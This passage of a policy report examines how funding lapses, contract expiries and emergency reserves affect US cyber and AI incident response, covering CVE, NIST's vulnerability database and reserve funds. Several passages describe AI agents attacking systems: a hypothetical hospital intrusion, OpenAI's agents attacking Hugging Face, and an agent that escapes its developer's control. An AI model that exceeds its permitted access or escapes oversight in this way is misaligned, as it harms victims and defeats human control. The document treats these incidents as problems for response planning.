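The two-week periods would also keep CAISI from signing large computing contracts. If it employed 30 people at $200,000 each a year, it would have only about $153,000 left from each period's money after paying them. Congress could fix this by adopting the EU's rule and letting agencies commit a quarter of the previous year's money at the start of the default period. CAISI's total for the year would stay the same, but Congress would find it harder to cut the budget later because CAISI would already have committed more of it.

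## Cyber incident response when a contract or budget runs out

Cyber incident response had a serious scare in April 2025, when the contract funding the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme was about to run out. Automatic budget renewal would not have prevented this, because the US government already had money for the rest of the fiscal year. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it with funding from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and unrelated to CAISI.

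People responding to AI incidents depend on CVE numbers to identify software flaws. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital through a flaw in widely used software. The hospital's security team, the software's maker and the government's responders have to be sure they mean the same flaw, and other hospitals need to search their own systems for it. They can do both with a number such as CVE-2017-0144, which identifies the Windows flaw used in the 2017 WannaCry attack. Without a number, each company may use its own name for the flaw, and some will patch the wrong one.

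### The CVE contract in April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April, Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, wrote to the CVE programme's board that the "current contracting pathway" for running CVE and several related programmes would expire the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), the existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April. A board member recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025) that the letter leaked almost immediately.

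CISA later said it had extended the contract on the 15th, the same day as the letter. The news came out on Wednesday 16 April, when the contract was due to expire. The contract was worth $57.8 million and already included an option to continue for 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. So CISA did not have to invite new bids or renegotiate. An official had to exercise the option and fund it, and nobody did so until the last moment.

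The board met that Wednesday afternoon and learned that there would be no interruption. A CISA representative assured members that support for the programme went "straight up to the top" of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025).

By the time the contract was extended, others had started planning to do without it, and CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* described rival organisations forming. Some board members set up the CVE Foundation to look for a way to run the programme without depending on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began work on its own way of identifying software flaws. VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep issuing them if the central system faltered.

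A week later, on 23 April, CISA's Hartman wrote in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that "there was no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue." The CVE Foundation (2025) met CISA officials the next day and called the talks encouraging. When The Record later asked another CISA official what had changed since April, he repeated Hartman's explanation almost word for word.

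Barsoum's account was slightly different. He said that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme running, which suggests that somebody had to find it. The two accounts are compatible if CISA had enough money overall but had not yet assigned any to this contract. MITRE would have stopped adding flaws in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A larger appropriation would not have helped with an unsigned contract, whereas requiring CISA to decide on the option 90 days before it expires probably would have.

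None of the fallback bodies could have taken over on 17 April. The Foundation had only just announced itself, ENISA's system was unfinished, and a private company's reserved numbers would eventually run out. If CISA had missed the deadline, companies would probably have spent several weeks reporting flaws under different names while arguing about who should assign the numbers.

### Who pays now

CISA still funds the CVE program. The contract extension was due to end on 16 March 2026, and in January board members raised reports that funding would run out again. They learned that it would not run out in March and that operations and planning extended "well beyond that timeframe" (CVE Board, 2026). CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract.

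The new arrangement may be considerably safer than the old one. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that the programme used to compete with others for whatever CISA had left over. He understands that CISA now funds it before dividing up the remainder, and calls this "a huge change".

However, Allor was relaying his own understanding, which outsiders cannot check. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request had gone unanswered by March. A person close to the programme described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Organisations that rely on CVE know that the expiry date has moved but don't know the new date, so they cannot prepare for it.

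The early renegotiation was fortunate, because on 16 March 2026 the Department of Homeland Security was 31 days into a funding lapse that would last 76. If CISA had again left the renewal until the last day, it would have needed money from an earlier year or a legal exception to sign. The officials who handle the paperwork might also have been furloughed.

Some members of Congress want to put CISA's role in the CVE programme into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). This could strengthen the programme, but officials have warned against rules that would make it harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). There is also concern about who would control the board. According to runZero, CISA's director would appoint all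 the rotating members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and others. At least five of the initial members would have to come from the existing board, which had 24 members in March, so most of them could lose their seats.

A legal duty to run CVE would give officials a stronger reason to renew the contract on time. But someone would still have to sign it, and board members who depend on CISA for their seats might be slower to complain if nobody did.

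### CISA in the lapses of 2025 and 2026

CISA's own staff were much more exposed to funding lapses than CAISI's. All three lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 affected Homeland Security, so CISA had no appropriation for 123 days, compared with 43 for CAISI.

Friedman reported that before the 2025 lapse, CISA expected to keep about a third of its employees at work. If it kept the same share through all three lapses, an average of about 61 per cent of its staff were working over the seven months. The loss of emergency capacity was probably smaller than this suggests, because managers would have kept the people they most needed in an attack and could recall others. But the average doesn't reflect the strain on those who stayed. Over 76 days, excepted employees, many of whom could earn more at a private security company, would have had to wait for about five fortnightly payments.

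Because the legal exception requires an imminent threat, it is hard to justify continuing training, exercises and routine security checks during a lapse. The harm from postponing them tends to appear later. If a hospital misses a check in March and attackers break in that September, nobody can say with confidence that the check would have kept them out. A lapse can therefore do considerable damage that barely shows up in incident figures.

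CVE's intake, at least, kept working. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were roughly 33 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), although CISA had no appropriation on 50 of that quarter's 90 days. A furlough at CISA affects the programme less because MITRE runs it under contract and outside organisations assign the numbers. There were 453 of these organisations in April 2025, mostly outside the federal government, and their staff keep working during a CISA furlough. The submission figures do not show how quickly anyone dealt with the flaws.

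The 2025 funding lapse coincided with a legal gap that money in reserve could not have filled. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks, expired along with the funding on 30 September 2025. The stopgap that ended the shutdown revived the act, but only until 30 January 2026. In the week before that deadline, CVE's board was discussing rumours of another short extension. A company whose AI agent has attacked somebody may want its lawyers' approval before it tells the government, and the lawyers are likely to be more cautious if the protection is about to expire.

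The effects of these lapses are easy to confuse with those of earlier cuts. By March 2026 CISA had been through budget cuts, staff reductions and more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director, according to CSO Online. A shutdown plan gives the share of current employees who will stay, so it leaves out everyone who has already gone. If a hypothetical agency of 3,000 people loses a quarter of its staff and then keeps a third of the rest during a lapse, it has 750 people at work. The cuts removed 750 and the lapse sent home 1,500, but only the 1,500 come back when Congress passes a budget. The lapse does more harm over a few weeks, but the cuts probably do more over several years, especially if the people who left were the only ones who knew how to do a particular job.

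In the spring of 2026, NIST's staff could work normally while CISA's could not. A funding lapse in December would affect both agencies, and if an AI company reported an attack then, most of its usual contacts at the two might be on furlough.

### A database that stayed open and fell behind

NIST's National Vulnerability Database is the usual example of a service that survives a shutdown. It copies new CVE records within about an hour. Analysts then add the details that security teams need, such as a flaw's severity and the product versions it affects, in a step called enrichment. Security software can use these details to search a company's computers for affected products automatically.

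In January 2018 the Department of Commerce listed the database, along with the national time service, among the operations it would maintain during a funding lapse. It planned to do the same in 2023, and during the 2025 lapse NIST said it would keep updating the database's pages. Using contractors as analysts probably also helps, since money already committed to a contract can still be spent after an appropriation lapses.

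The National Vulnerability Database almost stopped working in February 2024, even though there was no government shutdown. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the problem to a change of contractor and the loss of a funder, and says NIST's managers were late in handling both.

The contractor problem began in January 2021, when a larger company bought the firm that supplied the analysts. NIST had reserved the contract for small businesses, so the firm could not take part in the renewal. Managers knew this by July 2022, 19 months before they needed a replacement in place.

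Meanwhile, the database ran short of money. CISA had helped pay for it through an agreement with NIST that the two agencies renewed each year. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the total, but did not renew the agreement in fiscal 2024. The NIST manager responsible for the database was unwilling to ask for more money because of competing priorities. NIST's leaders transferred some money to the database only after enrichment had been nearly stopped for over a month.

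NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024. It had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, but training the full team took until November. The inspector general calculated that meeting the deadline would require processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST had never processed more than 5,000. Even with every analyst trained and working only on enrichment, it could have processed only about 5,300 a month. The three-month gap between contracts caused a backlog that grew from around 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

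The backlog included some of the most dangerous flaws. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal agencies have two weeks to fix them. The inspector general examined 226 of these and found that NIST had not enriched 34 per cent (about 77) within one working day. The inspector general chose the one-day standard, so missing it does not mean that NIST broke a rule, but a delay of several days uses up much of the two weeks that agencies have.

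NIST accepted the inspector general's recommendations but disputed the report's fairness. Its lawyers argued that the evaluation ignored NIST's legal duties and the growth in flaws that came with AI. CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) describes other defenders who blame budget cuts. The criticism seems right for February 2024, given how long managers had known about the contract. Money and demand explain more of what happened afterwards. The inspector general estimates that scoring fewer flaws for severity would free about $800,000 over two years. That is about $400,000 a year, roughly 5 per cent of the database's 2023 funding and far too little to close the gap.

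### AI-discovered flaws

The gap has widened since, partly because AI models have become good at finding flaws. SC Media names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as one contributor. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new CVEs in 2026, and the total had passed 67,000 by 18 September. CVEForecast.org, which SC Media cites, projects about 96,000 for the full year.

That would be 8,000 flaws a month. If NIST tried to enrich all of them and matched its best month every month, the backlog would still grow by 3,000 a month, or 36,000 over a year, which is more than the whole backlog at the end of 2025. In April 2026 NIST said it would enrich only flaws that met new criteria. This was a reasonable choice, but organisations that use less common software now have to do more of the analysis themselves or buy it.

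The higher volume also makes any interruption more disruptive. At the 2026 rate, a 43-day halt in CVE numbering, the length of the 2025 lapse, would leave about 11,300 flaws without numbers. People would then have to sort that backlog while more than 260 new flaws arrived each day.

Some reports describe minor flaws, and others describe flaws that don't exist. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the security consultant Cian Heasley says AI is "adding noise as well as signal" because somebody has to check each credible-looking report. According to the same article, some flaws get a number almost immediately and others wait weeks or months. An AI testing centre can add to this load. If its testers ask a model to look for flaws in common software, they may find hundreds, and each one needs a number, a fix and someone to tell the maker. Better AI tools could help sort the reports,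 but responders would still need people to decide which ones to trust.

In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical because the plan did not address problems with software identifiers and CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress. Heasley noted that the plan also sets no deadlines.

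### A second payer or a second operator

Both systems came to depend on a single contract, with no successor ready when it ended. The database's history suggests that adding another payer or another operator does not automatically help.

The vulnerability database already had two funders. When CISA withdrew, the database lost half its funding, and NIST had no agreement or reserve to cover the difference. Suppose each of two funders has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing to pay in a given year. If the service needs both, the chance of a gap is 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single funder. If either can cover the whole cost, the chance falls to 1 per cent. But two US agencies are not independent, because a single funding lapse can stop both. A foreign government or a group of companies would offer better protection if it agreed in advance to cover the full cost for a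 few months. It would probably want some say over the programme in return, which CISA might not welcome.

In May 2024, as NIST's backlog grew, CISA also began duplicating some of the work NIST did for the database, through its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment. NIST could not use CISA's data fully until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had done the work. In December 2024 CISA stopped recording which products each flaw affects, the slowest part of the job, so NIST again became the only government source for that information. Both agencies used the same contractor, so a failure at that company could have stopped both programmes.

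The inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases in which the two agencies had done the same work and put the cost to NIST at about $200,000, excluding overheads, or less than $10 a case. That would have been cheap insurance for a database with some 300,000 users a month if either agency had been able to take over from the other. Neither could, so the duplication gave NIST little protection.

Duplicate numbers are more dangerous than duplicate analysis. In April 2025 the CVE board discussed an organisation that had assigned new numbers to flaws that already had them. Its supervising body contacted it, and it promptly withdrew the duplicates. This worked because both belonged to one system with a clear chain of authority. If separate American and European systems give the same flaw different numbers, neither operator can order the other to withdraw its number. A hospital's software might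 then treat one flaw as two, or miss a warning that uses the other number.

Two authorities may also disagree about how to rate a flaw. The inspector general had two specialists independently score each of 69 flaws, and their detailed ratings matched in only eight cases. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and check every score. Even so, responders with two conflicting official ratings would have to decide which to believe during an attack.

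Europeans still have good reasons to want their own system, because they depend on a contract that they do not pay for and cannot read, and they came within a day of losing the service. CSO Online reports discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, to refer to ENISA's identifier instead of CVE. ENISA could prevent most of the confusion by also recording the matching CVE number for every flaw. Somebody would have to maintain these links, though, and the links would be least reliable for new flaws, which responders care about most.

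A standby operator for the existing system looks better than a permanent rival. It would keep a current copy of the records and software, have legal permission to take over, and practise doing so once a year. It could also hold a reserved block of numbers: 24,000 would last three months at the 2026 rate, and nobody would have to reconcile them afterwards because they would come from the same series. The operator's staff would need regular practice, since NIST's new analysts took about six months to train.

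Because the current contract is secret, a possible successor to MITRE cannot estimate the cost of taking over. It would need to know what MITRE does for the money, when the contract ends, and whether anyone else may use the software. A government that sets up a shared register of AI incidents could avoid this problem by publishing these terms of its first contract, before any operator becomes hard to replace.

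## Emergency reserves and what one for AI incidents would need

A standby operator or response team needs a funder who can pay it on the day of an incident, and Congress rarely acts that fast. Health officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that requesting emergency money can take two to three months. Staff must write the request while running the response, and both their department and the White House budget office must approve it before Congress sees it, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

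The US government has reserve funds for outbreaks, cyberattacks and natural disasters, and its nuclear regulator gets similar protection by saving unspent money. The outbreak fund has worked well, the cyber fund seems to have gone mostly unused, and the disaster fund ran low in the spring of 2026.

### Money for outbreaks

When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services had no working reserve. Officials found some money that Congress had approved for Ebola, but they had to make sure they could legally spend it on Zika and work out how diverting it would affect existing programmes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could find no federal money for materials to advise pregnant women in Puerto Rico, and private donors eventually paid for them.

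Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund two years later, with money that does not expire. The health secretary can release the money by declaring a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The secretary can also release it before declaring one, by determining that an infectious disease emergency has "significant potential to imminently occur" and could affect national security or Americans' health. The CDC may then spend the money itself or transfer some to other health accounts.

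The power to act on a potential emergency has let the secretary open the fund early. On 22 January 2020 the secretary opened it for COVID-19, nine days before he declared a public health emergency, and the CDC spent the money on airport screening, laboratory equipment and overtime. In 2022 the fund was opened for mpox 48 days before an emergency was declared. In 2021 it paid for work on Ebola in Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, before the disease could reach the United States.

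A flexible trigger doesn't guarantee a quick decision. US mpox cases were already rising in May 2022, but the secretary did not approve the money until 17 June, and the CDC began using it in July.

COVID-19, the fund's first emergency, nearly emptied it. By January 2020 Congress had put in $135 million and allowed a transfer of $30 million out, leaving $105 million. The CDC committed $104.4 million of that to COVID-19 that fiscal year. The balance is large today ($541.3 million in March 2026) because Congress added $600 million during the pandemic. Regular top-ups alone would not have been enough, because they came to $200 million between 2019 and May 2023 while $241 million went out.

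The health department also has an older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund of 1983. In principle it is the more useful of the two, because it covers chemical, nuclear and weather emergencies as well as disease. But its last use was for an outbreak in 1993, which was also the last year Congress gave it money. It now holds $56,508, enough to pay one tester for a little over three months at NIST's costs.

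### The cyber fund

Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in the infrastructure law of November 2021 so that CISA could help victims of major cyberattacks. The *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024) puts the fund's size at $100 million. Congress approved the money in advance, in annual instalments of $20 million. Each instalment became available on 1 October even if that year's budget was late, so a lapse in CISA's annual funding does not close the fund.

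The rules for using the federal cyber response fund are stricter than those for outbreak funds. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the secretary of homeland security must first declare a significant incident. To do so, the secretary must consult the National Cyber Director and determine that a specific significant incident has occurred or is about to occur, and that other available resources are probably insufficient to deal with it. The secretary cannot delegate this decision. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed by the secretary, who must publish it within 72 hours in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without naming the people or companies affected.

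CISA can then fund malware analysis, searches for intruders, replacement hardware and software, and grants. It may help public bodies and private companies, either free or for a fee.

At least one instalment has gone unused for years. The budget office released the 2023 money in November 2022, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022), but required the Department of Homeland Security to submit a plan for running the fund and then wait five business days before committing anything. The instalment was $19.95 million after a small deduction for the department's inspector general. On 30 September 2025, the budget office still expected the full $19.95 million to carry over into the next year, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025). CISA may have spent money from another instalment, but it would probably have drawn on this one if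 it had used the fund heavily.

There may have been serious cyberattacks in those years even though the fund stayed closed. To declare an incident, the secretary has to find that CISA's ordinary resources are inadequate, and a department may be reluctant to announce that in public. CISA could also have handled each attack from its regular budget, in which case the fund was working as intended. The last instalment under the 2021 law came in fiscal 2026. The money expires on 30 September 2028, six weeks before the secretary's power to declare an incident ends.

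### Disaster relief during a lapse

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Disaster Relief Fund is hundreds of times larger. The administration requested $28.4 billion for it for 2027, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Once the President declares an emergency or a major disaster, the fund pays for help to survivors, emergency work and generally at least 75 per cent of the eligible costs of state and local governments. It also pays the salaries of roughly 10,000 FEMA staff, who therefore keep getting paid during a funding lapse, according to Newsmax's *FEMA Disaster Fund Drops Below $3 Billion Trigger* (2026).

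This arrangement came under strain in 2026. In January the White House warned that a funding lapse would endanger the response to a winter storm. According to The Independent's *FEMA could still support winter storm response in a shutdown*, experts and former officials disagreed, because the disaster relief fund would still have $7 billion to $8 billion even if the stopgap's money expired. They were right in the short term. The Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed on 14 February, and Roll Call's *Disaster relief fund threatened as partial shutdown takes hold* (2026) reports that six days later the fund still held $9.6 billion, normally enough for the first 60 to 90 days of a major disaster.

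But the lapse lasted 76 days. *FEMA disaster relief fund nearly empty, officials say* (Everett, 2026) reported that by late February the administration was preparing payments that would take the fund's balance just below $5 billion. In late April the balance fell below $3 billion. Staff pay, at $300 million to $400 million a month, accounted for between a tenth and a seventh of the decline. Most of the rest presumably went to disaster relief.

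FEMA starts rationing its disaster fund when the balance falls to $3 billion. These restrictions, called Immediate Needs Funding, are meant to keep enough cash for at least one more catastrophe. During the funding lapse, FEMA continued to pay for aid to survivors, firefighting grants, current emergency work and the staff running it, but stopped reimbursing states for finished work and paused long-term rebuilding and projects to limit future damage (FEMA 2026). Rural hospitals waiting for money from past disasters had to wait longer. FEMA had rationed the fund several times since 2003, most recently in August 2024, but never before during a lapse.

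The fund was short of money even before the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026), FEMA has begun every fiscal year since 2023 expecting the fund not to cover the year's major disasters. The report notes that administrations often request only part of what the fund needs, and FEMA's budget documents have warned for many years that any disaster costing the fund more than $500 million would require extra money from Congress. On 4 December, governors again asked for a bill to provide extra money, in the National Governors Association's *NGA Letter on disaster supplemental appropriations bill* (2026). If the stopgap expires a week later, the fund would presumably lose any stopgap money it has not yet committed and fall back on its older balance, as it did in February.

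### The nuclear regulator's savings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, can get through a short funding lapse without a special fund. Congress has always funded its salaries and expenses with no-year money, which does not expire, apart from some sums with a two-year limit. The NRC can therefore use whatever is left in September to pay staff in October.

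The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to use this carryover before furloughing staff, according to its *Lapse Plan Summary Overview* (2025), dated the day before the 2025 lapse. The money would sustain critical health and safety work and other priorities, including those in a presidential order on reforming the commission. Once it ran out, the commission would furlough 1,837 of its 2,665 employees.

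The summary gives no figure for the balance. In its shutdown timetable, the commission assumes that carryover will last at least ten working days. The 2025 lapse covered 29 working days, so if the money had lasted only ten, most of the staff would have been at home for almost four weeks. Some activities could have continued for longer because different funds run out at different times. For example, fees pay for the fingerprint checks on nuclear workers, and the commission may keep those fees until it has spent them.

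An AI testing unit could copy much of this plan at almost no cost. As soon as funding lapses, the chief financial officer estimates how many days the balance will last and updates the chairman daily. Managers identify in advance which contracts can continue because they already have enough money and need no supervision from federal staff. If the staff on duty cannot handle a problem, the commission recalls the right specialist, who counts as excepted until the problem is solved. CAISI's managers could add the same provision to their own plan to recall the only person who knows how to run a particular test.

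The commission's shutdown plan assigned only 172 employees to the protection of life and property but 571, more than a fifth of its workforce, to the President's constitutional duties. The summary does not explain why. The Department of Commerce's lawyers could cite the plan if they wanted to use the constitutional ground for some of CAISI's work, though it is not a court ruling.

| | Outbreak fund | Cyber fund | Disaster Relief Fund | NRC carryover |
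|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $541.3 million in March 2026 | $100 million over five years | $9.8 billion when funding lapsed in February 2026 | No figure in the plan's summary |
| Period of availability | No limit | To 30 September 2028 | No limit, except for stopgap money | Mostly no limit |
| Trigger | Health emergency, declared or imminent | Significant incident, and other resources inadequate | President declares an emergency or disaster | Annual funding lapses |
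| Permitted uses | Preventing, preparing for and fighting infectious disease | Technical help, equipment and grants for victims | Relief, rebuilding and staff pay | The agency's ordinary work |
| Replenishment | Yearly top-ups ($25 million in 2026) and emergency laws | No further instalments after 2026 under the 2021 law | Annual and emergency appropriations | Whatever the agency has not committed |
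| Reporting | Congress ended a fortnightly reporting duty in 2024 | Immediate notice, then a report within 180 days | Monthly, with the date the money will run out | Daily estimates to the chairman |
| Record | Opened for three diseases by 2023 | 2023 instalment intact in September 2025 | Rationing from late April 2026 | First resort in the 2025 lapse plan |

### Could the cyber fund have paid after the Hugging Face attack?

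In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a private company. The US cyber fund was created before incidents of this kind, but its wording is broad enough to cover much of the response to them.

Under the law, an incident is significant if it causes, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The definition doesn't require a human attacker or a hostile state, and the secretary must tell Congress who the perpetrator was only "if known". The law excludes incidents on national security systems and certain other government systems, but not attacks on a private company's servers.

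Harm to public confidence would have been the easiest to argue. Many organisations download software from Hugging Face, so even a small intrusion would give them reason to wonder whether someone had tampered with it. If investigators suspected tampering, the secretary could also have cited likely harm to the economy before any customer reported damage.

The finding about resources would have been much harder to make. OpenAI is a rich company with its own security staff, and CISA's funding lapse had ended on 30 April. A lawyer would ask why the two could not pay for the response together. The secretary would have had a better case if the same attack had come in March, when CISA had no annual appropriation. Even then, CISA could not have used the fund to replace its missing budget, because the law requires the fund to supplement other money for the response, not replace it.

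If the secretary had made both findings, CISA could have helped Hugging Face look for intruders and analyse what the agents had left behind. It could also have paid to check other organisations. *Senate Report 117-257*, on a bill to set up such a fund, describes the response work as including assessments of the risks to a whole sector or region. The 2023 and 2026 instalments alone came to $39.9 million, which should buy a great deal of forensic work.

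CAISI's part is less certain. The fund can pay for "analytic support", and CISA's director coordinates other federal agencies' help, so CAISI's testers could probably have advised on what the agents were capable of. The most valuable questions for preventing another attack would be why the agents attacked and whether OpenAI's next model would do the same, but work on those questions is harder to describe as response and recovery.

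So the fund could lawfully have paid for help to the victim, provided the secretary was willing to determine that other funding was insufficient. The fund is poorly suited to an agent that has escaped but not yet attacked anyone, because the secretary can act on an imminent incident only if it is a specific one, and at that stage the agent's destination may be unknown.

### Idle money and expiring money

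One objection to any reserve is that legislators looking for savings target unspent money. The 1983 health fund is a warning of a different problem, because Congress stopped adding money to it rather than raiding it.

The outbreak fund is a better test, and it has survived surprisingly well. In 2023 Congress cancelled a good deal of unspent pandemic money, including an estimated $1.5 billion at the CDC. The reserve held $560.5 million at the end of May that year and $528.5 million when fiscal 2024 began, according to OpenOMB's *Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund*, so it lost little to the cancellation, if anything. One likely reason is that the CDC had used the reserve for three diseases in three years and could name what it had bought. The cyber fund would be harder to defend this way.

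Letting money expire prevents it from building up but has its own drawbacks. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. At that ratio, the last week accounts for almost 9 per cent of the year's spending, compared with about 2 per cent if spending were even.

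Liebman and Mahoney assessed the late purchases using the quality ratings of information technology projects. Projects from the end of the year had substantially lower ratings. In an earlier version of the work (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013), they calculated that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. One agency that could keep its unused technology money for the following year had neither the rush nor the drop in quality. Using a model of how agencies spend, they estimated that letting money roll over could raise the value of the spending to society by up to 13 per cent. Partial versions of the rule achieved much of that gain.

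The comparison group is a single agency, which may have been better run for other reasons. The 13 per cent is also the top of a model's range, not a measurement. Still, the year-end rush is large, and it would make a one-year emergency reserve nearly useless, because managers who must spend the money by September or lose it will probably soon stop holding it back. CAISI has some protection if NIST's research account is no-year money, but AISI has less because it normally loses its unspent money in March.

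### Who decides to open a reserve

Legislators have good reason to dislike loose triggers, because when Congress lets a secretary spend on emergencies that have not happened yet, it gives up some control over what counts as an emergency. Congress can also lose interest in oversight. In March 2020 it required reports on the outbreak fund every two weeks for a year after each declaration, as Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) records. It repealed the reporting requirement four years later, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *General Powers and Duties*.

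Discretion can also become political. An Associated Press analysis in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) found that President Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that his denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. This pattern does not prove a motive, because storms and the quality of applications differ between states, but governors planning for a disaster have to allow for it. If one official could open an AI reserve at will, a victim or a developer on bad terms with the White House would also worry that politics could affect whether the money was released.

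Strict triggers, by contrast, can delay spending. The cyber fund requires a cabinet secretary to decide personally, after consulting another official and judging whether other budgets are sufficient. In the first hours of an attack nobody knows what the response will cost, so that judgement is partly guesswork, and a secretary who fears being wrong can wait for more information.

The law could reduce this conflict by separating a small first payment from the rest. The head of the response unit could release a tenth of the reserve after recording in writing that an AI system had entered computers without permission, or that its developer could not confirm it had shut the system down. An engineer can check either fact in an afternoon. Releasing more would require a minister's decision and immediate notice to the legislature. Officials would sometimes make the first payment by mistake, but a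 mistake could cost no more than a tenth of the reserve, and legislators would read about it in the report.

### Terms for an AI reserve

Most of the other terms can be copied from existing funds. The money should not expire, and Congress should appropriate several years of it in advance, as it did for the cyber fund. The budget office could still attach conditions when it releases the money, so the unit would need an approved operating plan before its first incident. Otherwise, it might have to write one during the incident and then wait five business days.

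The permitted uses should cover work involving the developer as well as the victim. After an agent escapes, responders may need to preserve the developer's records, run the same model under controlled conditions and search for copies elsewhere. Much of the expertise for this is outside government. The cyber fund can be used to sign standby contracts before any declaration. With the same authority, a unit could agree prices and security clearances with outside evaluators and computing suppliers before an incident. This would also make use of the reserve when it would otherwise be idle.

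If the reserve could pay responders' salaries, they would keep working through a lapse, as they do at FEMA. Thirty people at $200,000 a year would cost about $707,000 over a lapse as long as the one in 2025. To keep payroll from using up the money for emergencies, the reserve could set in advance its own version of FEMA's $3 billion threshold, below which it would pay only for live incidents.

Replenishment needs the most attention, because neither the health department's old emergency fund nor CAISI's one-off award from the Technology Modernization Fund had a way to be replenished. A law could require the administration to request a refill within 30 days whenever the balance falls below half. Congress could still refuse, but it would have to consider the request. Monthly estimates of when the fund will run out would also help, because they would give legislators a date instead of a vague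 warning. Congress has required such estimates from FEMA for its disaster fund, according to the agency's *December 2024 Disaster Relief Fund Report* (2024).

Developers could also refill the reserve when their systems cause an incident. CISA can already charge for its help, but under the U.S. Code the cyber fund can accept only appropriations and reimbursements from federal agencies. If OpenAI had paid for the work at Hugging Face, its money could not have gone back into the fund. An AI reserve would need a clause allowing payments from developers, and the unit should be able to spend first and bill the developer later, so that a dispute over fault doesn't delay the response.

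## Research grants that are cancelled or withheld

In fiscal 2026 Congress largely protected the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, but the foundation still made far fewer new grants than usual. A university team working on AI safety can therefore go without money even when Congress protects the budget, because the executive branch controls most of the steps between the vote and the grant.

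The White House had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 per cent. According to Cummings (2026), *Congress Saves NSF from 57% Cut, Funds 10,000 New Awards*, this would have reduced an applicant's chance of success from about one in four to one in fourteen. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, about 3 per cent less than the year before, which Cummings expected to fund 10,000 new awards.

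By early July 2026, the National Science Foundation had made 2,179 awards, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in 2021 to 2024, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. Awards sped up over the summer and reached 6,200 by mid-September, compared with 8,600 a year earlier (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). Even 2025 had been a poor year. Using a slightly different method, Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, counted about 8,650 awards for the full year, the fewest since 1985.

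The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026), citing *Nature*, attributes the low number of new grants mainly to $1 billion of the foundation's budget that the White House is withholding. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese report on the same *Nature* article, quotes an unnamed employee who says most of this money is for a new programme of large projects in fields such as advanced materials and AI. On Ross's figures, the average new grant in 2025 was worth about $694,000, so $1 billion would have paid for about 1,440 more grants, a little over half of the drop since 2025. Much of the rest of the drop probably comes from a change in how the foundation pays for grants.

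The withheld money may still reach researchers. The foundation has two years to commit each year's appropriation, so it has until September 2027 to commit what is left of its 2026 money, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). It has traditionally committed the money in the first year, though, and a team that needed a grant in spring 2026 may no longer exist when the money arrives.

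### Cancelled grants and AI safety

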